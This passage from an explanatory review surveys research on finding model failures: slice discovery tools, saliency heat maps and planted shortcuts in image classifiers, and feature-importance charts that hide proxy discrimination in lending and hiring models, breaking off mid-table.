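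A medical study illustrates the first three steps. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* (Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan, 2026) examined two models that estimate how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. The researchers turned 4,010 ultrasound videos into vectors and clustered them, combining the results of many runs because clusters can change with the algorithm's settings and random starting point. They then compared the average error inside each cluster with the error outside it. The slices that the two models shared suggested that both had difficulty with videos recorded with a contrast agent and videos with a poor view of the heart.

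People often skip the fifth step, but without it they can easily mistake bad luck for a weakness in the model. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every kind of image. In a random slice of 10 images, it still has a 12% chance of getting at least four wrong, which would put its accuracy at least 20 points below average. Among 1,000 such slices, about 120 would look this bad by chance. Real tools return hundreds or thousands of slices. *HiBug2* (2025) reports between 384 and 1,086 error slices for three models that classify bears, and 11,357 for one that detects people's poses.

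### Whether people describe slices correctly

Earlier evaluations often judged slices by coherence, meaning how easily someone could find a description that fitted most of the images. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) also checked whether the model really did perform worse on images that matched the descriptions.

The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and studied its failures on five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. PlaneSpot and another algorithm, Domino, each produced 20 slices, or sets of images. PlaneSpot uses vectors from the model being tested, while Domino uses vectors from CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more sets by picking the model's errors at random.

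The participants were 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each saw 20 images from each of 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced the slices. For each slice, they wrote a hypothesis about where the model did worse and marked the images that fitted it. Three students examined each slice, and the study collected 180 hypotheses in all.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers searched their pool of test images for up to 40 that matched the description. They then calculated the gap in accuracy:

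gap = accuracy on the object in general − accuracy on images that match the description

They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They found fewer than 15 matching images for 44 of the 180 hypotheses, so the percentages of correct hypotheses below cover only the other 136. The averages in the last column cover all 180.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description (average) |
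|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. The Domino result is evidence, from a study with a proper comparison condition, that slice discovery can help people with technical training. But even with Domino, about a quarter of the testable hypotheses were wrong, and with PlaneSpot about half were.

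Coherence did not help distinguish correct hypotheses from wrong ones. PlaneSpot's slices were as coherent as Domino's and no harder to describe. Across both algorithms, the number of images that fitted a description was almost uncorrelated with the size of the accuracy gap (correlation 0.08). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

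Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. In their study, the model missed 17% of giraffes. Suppose it missed 15% of the giraffes standing next to zebras, or 30 out of 200 photographs. An algorithm could fill a slice with 20 of those failures. Someone looking at the slice would see zebras in every picture and conclude that zebras confuse the model, although it misses slightly fewer giraffes than usual when zebras are present. A team that acted on this conclusion would spend money on photographs of zebras without fixing the problem.

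People also disagreed about what they saw. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. They all agreed that one slice showed broccoli on pizza, but had three unrelated ideas about another. The diagnosis and the repair can therefore depend on who looks. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use this disagreement by testing several candidate descriptions of each slice.

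The study provides less evidence about dataset bias than its results might suggest. The hypotheses that the researchers had to drop described groups that were rare in the test images, and representation bias is most likely to harm rare groups. The errors arose naturally, so nobody knew every group on which the model failed or how many of these groups the students missed. The study also included no domain experts, who might have described the slices differently.

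### Newer tools and their users

More recent tools let people explore slices and try out their own ideas, but researchers have not always measured whether those ideas are right. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) built *Divisi*, a tool for tables of data, where a rule such as "business travellers who rated the Wi-Fi as poor" can define a slice precisely. They watched 13 data scientists use it on a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. The model being examined predicted passengers' satisfaction and was wrong 4.8% of the time. Eight participants found that it did worse on customers outside the airline's loyalty programme, and seven noticed the same for passengers who had given several neutral ratings.

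Participants valued the unexpected findings. Most of those who had analysed subgroups before had written their own filters, and one said this limited them to features they were already interested in. But five of the 13 wondered whether some of the patterns were due to chance or spurious correlations. Divisi sets aside part of the data to reduce false discoveries, but participants could not use it to check this for a particular slice. The study had no planted bias and no group working without the tool, so it does not measure how much Divisi improved on the participants' usual methods.

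In *VISLIX* (2025), six engineers who work on driver-assistance systems examined object detectors with a tool that also uses a language model to describe each slice. One of them suspected that snow made cars harder to detect and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The search returned 13 errors, and the tool calculated that the detector had found only 27% of the cars in the resulting slice. These figures imply just three correct detections. The search feature is meant for testing hypotheses, but it repeats the problem with the zebras. It covers only images in which the detector made a mistake, so snowy scenes that the detector handled perfectly could not count against the hypothesis.

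The engineers praised the tool, though two found its descriptions superficial. Some descriptions gave the wrong cause. According to one, a dog detector made errors because it mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog. The researchers thought it more likely that these objects had hidden part of the animal. The engineers also noticed that some apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. In one slice, a detector had correctly found cars that the human labeller had missed. The right fix there is to correct the labels. Simply collecting more images of the same kind might add more of the same mistakes.

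Some newer methods try to give people better information for this decision. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts from a description and checks whether errors become steadily more common as images fit it more closely. This suits descriptions with no clear boundary, such as "far from the camera". *CB-SLICE* (2026) separates slices in which the model misreads a concept from those in which it reads every concept correctly but the combination is rare. A rare combination suggests that the training data contain too few such examples, so collecting more is a sensible fix. However, the method needs a model built around concepts someone has already named, which brings back part of the problem slice discovery was supposed to solve.

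Collecting data for the worst slices can improve a model even if nobody describes them. In the HiBug2 experiments, adding 500 images chosen from a bear classifier's worst slices raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more data. In the VISLIX study, retraining a person detector on images resembling eight slices that engineers had saved raised its average precision from 75.4% to between 78% and 79%, while retraining on the original data lowered it to 72.7%. The study did not include slices chosen by the algorithm alone, so the engineers' contribution to the improvement is unknown.

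## Image explanations and unknown shortcuts

A person looking at a slice has to guess why the model fails on it. Explanations of individual images offer evidence by marking the part of the picture that led to the prediction. Much of the confidence in these explanations goes back to a small experiment with photographs of wolves and huskies.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 photographs they had chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

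They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations. Before the explanations, 12 of the 27 mentioned snow or the background, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 did, and 3 trusted the classifier.

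The study had no group that looked twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The flaw was also easy to find. Both errors shown to the students pointed to snow, which covers a large area and is easy to name, and nearly half of the students spotted it from the predictions alone. A shortcut in knee X-rays could be harder to find, because an engineer may see no errors and a hospital tag is a small mark in a corner.

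In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) gave 242 laypeople a similar task with better controls. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without any help. The classifier misclassified about half of the photographs, so someone who only recognised the animals would score about 50%. One group saw no explanations, another saw a dummy heat map that marked eye-catching regions regardless of the classifier, and six more groups each saw heat maps from a different attribution method.

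In the last round, people without explanations predicted 63% of the answers correctly, and people with the dummy map predicted 61%. The figure was 84% for Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from a network's later layers. It was 78% for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and also for Occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the output changes. These three methods improved predictions significantly compared with no explanation, while the other three did not. This is good evidence that a heat map can teach laypeople about a shortcut in the background.

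The advantage disappeared when the researchers asked 241 people to predict the answers of a network that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. Final scores ranged from 54% to 63% with explanations, compared with 59% without them. Colin and colleagues suspect that a heat map shows where to look but not what the network responds to there. For example, a bright patch on a fox's ear does not show whether the shape or the colour matters. Across their experiments, heat maps were more useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked less alike, as snow and grass do.

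### What people relied on

Deciding whether to use a model is a different task from predicting its answers. Adebayo and colleagues tested this decision in their 2020 experiments, in which heat maps exposed a planted background but not wrong labels. Their 54 quality testers saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, each with the predicted breed and a heat map. They rated the model and picked a reason from a list or wrote their own.

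The testers rejected a model trained on mislabelled images more firmly than the one with the background shortcut. The mislabelled-image model's median ratings with the three attribution methods were 1, 2 and 1, compared with 2, 2 and 3 for the shortcut model. The technical tests would suggest the reverse.

The testers' reasons explain this result. They overwhelmingly judged the mislabelled model by its predictions, because they could see it labelling dogs as the wrong breed. They did the same with a model whose top layer the researchers had reset to random values, and with one tested on breeds that weren't in its training data. A model with a shortcut can still give the right answer when the usual background is present, so its predictions give the viewer less evidence of a problem.

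Every tester saw heat maps, so the study does not show how people would have rated the models from predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that dogs are familiar. People may rely less on predictions when they cannot tell whether they are right, as most engineers could not with an X-ray.

### A planted tag, stripe and blur

Snow, sky and bamboo are backgrounds that anyone can see. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also expose a signal that the viewer does not know about. They used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray (the "bone age" task), grading arthritis from a knee X-ray and naming a dog's breed. In each task, they planted a signal in one class of the training images, either a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the bone-age data, for example, the tag appeared only on X-rays of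 children in the pre-puberty class.

Their test of whether a model had learned the signal, adding it to clean images that the model placed in other classes, gives a spurious score:

spurious score = images that switch to the associated class / images tested

If the tag moves 180 of 200 hand X-rays to the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9, which is above the cut-off of 0.85 for a faulty model. A sound model had to score below 0.1 for every signal and every class. These cut-offs separate faulty models clearly from sound ones, but exclude models that depend on a signal only moderately.

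They then compared pairs of heat maps on the same similarity scale as in 2020, the structural similarity index. Their rule of thumb is that 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The measures differ in which maps they compare:

| Measure | One map | The other map | Desirable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model, image with the signal | Ideal map that marks only the signal | High |
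| Cause for concern | Faulty model, image without the signal | Sound model, image without the signal | Low |
| False alarm | Sound model, image with the signal | Faulty model, image with the signal | Low |
| False alarm against the ideal | Sound model, image with the signal | Ideal map that marks only the signal | Low |

The cause-for-concern measure represents the case where an engineer does not know about the tag and happens to look only at X-rays without one. If the faulty model's maps look just like a sound model's, she cannot tell from them that anything is wrong.

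They tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients as the image gradually appears out of a black one) and guided backpropagation (which keeps only positive contributions as it traces the output back through the network). The bone-age results were as follows:

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
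|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

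The faulty model's heat maps marked the tag reasonably well when the image contained one. They barely marked the blur, even though it was in the image and the model depended on it. An engineer who already suspected the tag could therefore look for it with a heat map, but this would probably fail for the blur.

The other types of explanation had similar limits. For TCAV on the hand X-rays, the researchers chose concepts that included both the planted signals and regions a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints. When they tested the planted signals directly, TCAV revealed the faulty models' dependence on the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. Scores for the medical regions did not differ detectably between faulty and sound models, so an engineer who tested only those regions would not have found the shortcuts. A variant that finds its own concepts by segmenting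 images isolated the tag in only 25% of the images the researchers tried.

With training-point ranking, more of the top-ranked images contained the planted signal when the model was faulty, even for the blur. But the engineer has to start from a test image that contains the signal and then recognise what the results have in common. A standard quality measure for these rankings, the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, also rose when the model was faulty, so it could falsely reassure her.

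### False alarms

A heat map can also mark a tag that the model does not use. In the bone-age task, the gradient maps matched the ideal map at 0.65 for the faulty model and 0.56 for the sound one. In the dog-breed task, the sound model's gradient maps matched the ideal map better (0.76) than the faulty model's did (0.71). A bright tag on one of these maps is therefore little reason to conclude that the model depends on it.

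Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal score in the bone-age task, but also the highest scores for false alarms and cause for concern. The 2020 experiments suggest this is because its maps depend less on what the model has learned than a viewer would assume. The maps barely changed when the researchers reset a network's higher layers to random values. A method that mostly traces prominent edges will mark a tag in almost any model.

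*Feature salience* (2026) makes the broader argument that the prominence of a feature drives attributions, rather than how informative it is about the task. It also describes a subtler kind of false alarm, caused by a suppressor. This is a feature that has no relation to the outcome but helps the model to cancel out noise. Suppose a scanner brightens each X-ray by a random amount:

bone pixel = bone density + brightness

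corner pixel = brightness

A good model could subtract the corner pixel from the bone pixel to recover the bone density. A heat map would then correctly mark the corner, because the model uses it. But the corner does not predict the diagnosis, so the model has not taken a shortcut. According to *Feature salience*, a model can use a watermark in the same way, and attributions alone cannot distinguish this case from a shortcut. An engineer who mistook such a feature for a shortcut and stopped the model from using it might make the model worse.

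Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) try to correct for suppressors in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method transforms the weights of a local explanation, such as LIME, to reduce the influence of features that only cancel noise. It produced fewer false attributions than other methods on a benchmark of artificial images. A practical check that needs no new method is to paste the suspected tag onto other images and see whether the predictions change, which is similar to calculating the spurious score. This check works only for a signal that someone has already identified and can add or remove.

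### What 200 people recommended

The 200 participants in the 2022 study rated a dog-breed classifier on the same five-point scale, with 5 as the strongest recommendation. The researchers warned half of the groups that the model might depend on spurious signals. The median ratings were:

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
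|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who had not received the warning, because none led them to reject the faulty model conclusively. Even among people who had received it, only those who saw concept scores gave the model a median rating below the midpoint.

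This seems a little harsh. Without a warning or an explanation, people rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one. Each kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark these drops as statistically significant. With training-point ranking, the sound model also received a 3, so that explanation may only have made people more doubtful in general. Heat maps and concept scores separated the two models by a point. They would have been of some use to a team that investigated any drop in confidence, but not to one that deployed a model unless people clearly rejected it.

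However, medians on a five-point scale are crude, because a rating of 3 could come from someone who had found the signal or someone who was merely puzzled. Of the 200 participants, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 were very familiar with the subject, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. The result is therefore weaker evidence about practitioners than the paper's conclusions imply. It provides no evidence about clinicians, who would know which marks on a scan have a medical meaning.

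### No sound model to compare with

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret than the ratings. Adebayo and colleagues take them as evidence that heat maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But they define a high score as the bad result, and three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag and between 0.24 and 0.29 for the blur. These scores indicate weak similarity by their rule of thumb, so the faulty model's maps looked rather different from the sound model's, even on images without the signal.

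In their defence, an engineer would not see this difference, because she has only one model and one set of maps, with no sound model for comparison. Two sound models might also produce different maps because their training started from different random values. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each type and report small standard errors for the scores, but they do not compare sound models with one another, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the tag.

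But this defence also undermines the measure. If the engineer cannot make the comparison, her suspicion depends on whether the map looks wrong on its own, and the score doesn't measure that.

An explanation map may sometimes reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a model that learned to associate a white square in the corner with cars. On images with the square, the map's brightest point fell on that corner 96% of the time for a gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, it still fell there 56% and 92% of the time. A viewer who repeatedly saw an empty corner light up would have reason to investigate, even without a second model for comparison. The textbook nevertheless advises that these maps can reveal a shortcut only "if you know to check". The square's position also makes this shortcut easier to notice,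 because few people would expect an empty corner to identify a car. A blurred background would offer no such clue, because the highlighted area would contain things that might plausibly matter.

### Putting a classifier in the viewer's place

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to the 2022 study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They tested whether explanations contain any information about an unknown shortcut, whether or not a person can see it. In place of a human viewer, they used a machine-learning classifier that takes an explanation and labels the model behind it as faulty or sound.

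The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture. For each signal, the researchers trained 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on explanations from the other 30, using pictures it had not seen. The score is the share of explanations the classifier sorts correctly, so 50% is no better than guessing.

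The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average error measured in bits (the cross-entropy loss) would be:

loss = 1 − D

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If faulty and sound models produce the same explanations, D is 0 and the classifier can only guess, at a loss of 1 bit. If their explanations never overlap, D is 1 and the loss is 0. Real classifiers were seldom good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead. They obtained these scores on two sets of shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes:

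| Pictures and signal | Heat maps | Influential training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Every score is above 50%. The classifier identified the faulty models at least 98% of the time even from heat maps of 3dshapes pictures that did not contain the signal and did not belong to the class associated with it. A person would see nothing unusual in these heat maps.

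Cardozo and colleagues also tested the older measures on made-up heat maps for a simple task, some of them perfect explanations and others pure noise. The measures could hardly distinguish the two. The perfect maps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure, while the noise scored 0.965 and 0.996. Their own classifier could distinguish them, with 82% accuracy on the perfect maps and 51% on the noise. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had estimated that two images of random noise have a similarity below 0.00023. The similarity index must therefore depend heavily on the images and settings, and the rule of thumb for reading it may not carry over from one experiment to another.

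The reply succeeds as a criticism of the measures, but it does less to show that explanations can expose an unknown shortcut. The classifier's training included explanations from 70 models with the same signal, each labelled as faulty. The engineer in the arthritis case has no such collection, and she would need to know about the tag to build one. The classifier might be useful if it could learn from some kinds of shortcut and then detect a different one, such as noise after training on squares and stripes, but these scores do not test that. The results are also compatible with the 2022 ratings, because no people took part and the maps may contain a trace of the shortcut that a viewer can't see.

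### Predictions without explanations

People may not need an explanation if they can look at enough predictions. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which are made of blocks and differ in the position of their legs. They also linked block shape and colour to the type of animal. Blocks were mostly cubes in clear cases of Peeky and mostly round in clear cases of Stretchy. In ambiguous cases, Peekies were more likely to be blue and Stretchies red. Background colour and posture had no link with the type.

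The researchers could change one attribute at a time and see how the model's predictions changed. Changing the leg position reversed 41.7% of predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for shape and 2.6% for background. Colour and shape shifted the predictions consistently in one direction, while background shifted them in random directions. The correct answers were therefore that legs, colour and shape were relevant to the model, and that background and posture were not.

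The participants were 240 laypeople with a university degree, in three groups of 80. The researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the task and analysed the remaining 192. One group saw no explanation, only a grid of 50 pictures arranged in columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Another saw counterfactual explanations, in which each row showed an animal gradually changing as the model's prediction moved from one type to the other. The third saw concept-based explanations, which were sets of pictures with highlighted regions. Everyone then said whether each attribute was relevant.

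| Correct answers | Grid of predictions | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People who saw concepts did worse than chance. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every picture. Colour and shape also occupy the same blocks, so a highlight cannot separate them. This matters for dataset bias because, as Sixt and colleagues note, photographs of faces also show race and gender in overlapping features. A heat map over a face does not show whether the model is responding to skin tone or to expression.

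The result does not show that all concept-based explanations fail. An algorithm had chosen these concepts, nobody had named them, and they correlated only weakly with the model's output (0.21 to 0.34). With TCAV, which did best in the 2022 ratings, a person names the concept in advance, so the viewer does not have to work out what a highlighted region means.

Counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the grid overall, but they did help people find the colour bias. People using the grid identified this bias only slightly more often than by guessing. Counterfactuals also led more people to believe, wrongly, that the background mattered. Both differences were statistically significant, although Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons. The background did change slightly along each row, by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Of the 21 people who mentioned this change,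 12 took it as a sign that the background was relevant, while 9 thought it too small to matter.

Many participants who missed the colour bias expected a real pattern to hold in every picture. They saw both blue and red animals of each type, so they concluded that colour could not be relevant. Dataset biases usually have exceptions, so people could easily make the same mistake with real data.

The good result for shape may also overstate how well the grid shows what the model uses. Shape was a visible pattern in the pictures, but the model made little use of it, so some participants may have noticed a correlation in the data and assumed that the model relied on it. Participants were also helped by being given five attributes to judge, including the biased ones, while an engineer who does not know about the hospital tag has no such list.

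Sixt and colleagues asked about attributes rather than recommendations because people in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of the middling ratings in the 2022 study may therefore have come from people who saw the problem but did not think it serious enough to reject the model.

### Newer methods

Recent methods try to reduce the need for a person to inspect heat maps one at a time. Some search for unusual clusters of maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead adds up the scores within meaningful segments of the image and summarises them in a table. The table can reveal a shortcut that the model uses only occasionally and that barely affects its accuracy. It should be easier to read than hundreds of maps, but it needs a segment that corresponds to the shortcut. A background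 blur has no outline of its own, so the table might show only that the background matters.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that divides images into regions and ranks them by their attribution scores. It compares the rankings from three models: the one under test, a baseline with balanced data, and a model that predicts a sensitive attribute such as sex. A region is suspicious if it matters to the model under test and the attribute model but not to the baseline. This comparison can locate a shortcut that is too diffuse for a person to see in a single attribution map. However, someone must have recorded the attribute and suspected that it might matter, so OSCAR is better suited to investigating a suspected shortcut than to finding an unexpected one.

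People sometimes find an unexpected shortcut in a heat map. *Seeing Why* (2026) describes one that nobody had planted, in a study of quantum and optical image classifiers. In the heat maps, the evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge of the picture. The leopard photographs had a dark top row, with an average brightness of 50, compared with 88 in the row below and 150 in the top row of other classes. In a typical leopard picture, 89% of the net evidence lay in a two-pixel-wide border covering 23% of the area.

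The edge of a photograph is an unlikely place to find evidence of a leopard, so the map looked wrong even without a sound model for comparison. But the researchers who noticed this were studying the maps, and the paper does not test whether other users would have noticed it. They trimmed 4% from every side of the pictures to remove the frame. They had found the problem in the test pictures and kept using them, so the test set was no longer an independent check on the trimmed version. However, the training pictures had the same dark row, and there the border contained 98% of the evidence.

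## Feature-importance charts and discrimination through proxies

Loan and hiring models usually work from tables with named columns. A feature-importance chart shows the feature attribution of each column for a prediction. Unlike a heat map, it labels each attribution with the feature's name, so direct use of sex or race is easy to spot. However, the chart can easily hide discrimination through a proxy feature.

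### The same discrimination in two charts

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score, and the average score is 60. Half the applicants are women. Women and men have the same average income, but 75% of the women work part-time, compared with 25% of the men. The lender's first model takes 20 points off every woman's score. The developers then stop the model from using sex and retrain it. The new model takes 40 points off the score of anyone who works part-time.

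One applicant is a woman who works part-time and earns slightly more than average. Her chart compares her with the average applicant. The first model deducts 20 points because she is a woman. The average deduction for sex is 10 points, because half of the applicants are women, so her chart shows −10 for sex.

| | Model that uses sex | Model that uses part-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60 | 60 |
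| Income | +6 | +6 |
| Part-time work | 0 | −20 |
| Sex | −10 | 0 |
| Her score | 56 | 46 |

To detect discrimination in the first chart, a reader only has to find the row for sex, then check that other women also lose points and men gain them. In the second chart that row shows zero. But three quarters of women lose 20 points and one quarter gain 20, so their average difference from 60 is:

0.75 × (−20) + 0.25 × (+20) = −10

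Men are 10 points above the average by the same calculation, so the gap between women and men is 20 points under both models.

To find the gap in the second chart, a reader must know that part-time work is much more common among women, which the chart does not show. The reader must also judge whether part-time work is a fair reason to lower a score.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* discusses a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and those of graduates from all-women's colleges. Anyone would notice the word "women's" on a feature-importance chart, but only someone who knew that a college admits only women would recognize the bias from its name.

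### Why sex can score zero

The zero is correct under one way of calculating importance. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected score when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the applicant's features one at a time. Calculating the expected score requires an assumption about the features not yet revealed.

The interventional version fills in the unrevealed features with values drawn at random from the whole dataset. Revealing that the applicant is a woman then changes nothing, because the second model does not use sex. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that this version always gives zero importance to a feature that has no effect on the model's output.

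The conditional version fills them in with values typical of people who share the features already revealed. Once it reveals that the applicant is a woman, the chance that she works part-time rises from 50% to 75%, and her expected score falls by 10 points. If it reveals part-time work first, sex adds nothing. The averages over the two orders are:

sex: (−10 + 0) / 2 = −5

part-time work: (−20 − 10) / 2 = −15

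The same model now has a figure of −5 for sex. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), conditional values can reveal hidden dependencies in this way, but they are much harder to estimate. They can also give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In the paper's example, a model uses body mass index but not weight, and weight still receives some of the credit. The −5 therefore does not prove that the model uses sex, or that the feature it does use is illegitimate.

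*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement over which version to prefer. A reader who does not know which version produced a chart cannot safely interpret its figure for sex, whether or not that figure is zero.

### Testing a feature for what it reveals

A lender can also measure directly how much a feature reveals about sex or race. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test that looks for the feature value that most strongly indicates membership of a group. In the example, women make up half of all applicants but 75% of part-time workers, so knowing that an applicant works part-time raises the odds that the applicant is a woman from 1 to 3. Statisticians call this multiplier of 3 the Bayes factor.

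Women's colleges show why the test is applied to single values. Almost everyone who attended one is a woman, but most women studied elsewhere, so the overall correlation between college and sex may be weak. A model can still penalise graduates of those colleges.

Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, flags a feature when the group's share among people with some value reaches a threshold T:

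T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole dataset, and B is the Bayes factor the lender treats as strong enough evidence. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the data, but 37% for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a Bayes factor of about 614 for the smaller group, so the lender would miss many proxies for that group.

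The test does not show whether using a feature is fair. For instance, credit scores differ between demographic groups, yet Sharma notes that lenders have agreed to accept them. The test also examines one feature at a time, so it may miss several weak proxies that together identify a group.

Other methods need similar judgements. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) identifies unjustified proxies in single credit decisions using background knowledge, which someone has to supply. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a correction based on feature attributions narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it. The remaining features measured merit but were also correlated with protected attributes.

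### Laypeople judging loan applicants

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether laypeople notice bias through a proxy. They took about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women repaid on time. They also gave each borrower an invented university correlated with gender, and some were women's colleges. One model used gender, while a second used university instead and learned to penalise women's colleges.

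The 350 participants, all in the United States, predicted whether applicants would repay on time. Everyone saw the model's prediction, and 206 people also saw a bar chart of how each feature had contributed to it. Participants judged the first ten applicants before anyone mentioned fairness to them. They then answered questions about fairness, read a disclosure about the model's bias and judged ten more applicants.

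Each set contained five women and five men, and the model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay. The model's disparate impact, which Goyal and colleagues call parity, was therefore 40% / 60%, or about 0.67.

Over the first ten applicants, the charts exposed the direct bias. Among people working with the gender model, those who saw charts rated its fairness 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale and were 33 percentage points more likely to give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. With the university model, the charts made no significant difference to either measure, but people who saw them rated the model 0.69 points more predictable.

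The charts also made people's decisions less fair. The acceptance rate for women fell by 13 percentage points with the gender model and by 7 with the university model, while the rate for men did not change significantly. The decisions of the group most aware of the bias therefore moved closer to the model's biased predictions.

Participants' comments suggest a reason. Those who saw no charts judged universities by their own ideas of prestige, and some had a low opinion of co-educational universities that the model favoured. Some who saw charts adopted the model's view instead, and one of them wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

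Participants who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to resist the model's prediction, either by predicting that she would repay or by choosing "neutral". But Goyal and colleagues counted "neutral" as agreement with the model, so some of the agreement they measured may have come from people who doubted the prediction but were unwilling to reverse it.

The charts also raised measured accuracy, by 4 percentage points with the gender model and 2 with the university model. This is a weak argument in their favour because people could score higher by following the bias. The researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into the data, and their estimates of the correct answers included it.

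### Disclosing the bias and the proxy

After the first ten applicants, every participant read that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the usual threshold of 80%. About half of those working with the university model also saw how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The rest read a general warning about proxies that used postcode and race as the example.

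The table shows the changes in fairness ratings and parity. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Comparison | Gender model: rating | Gender model: parity | University model: rating | University model: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
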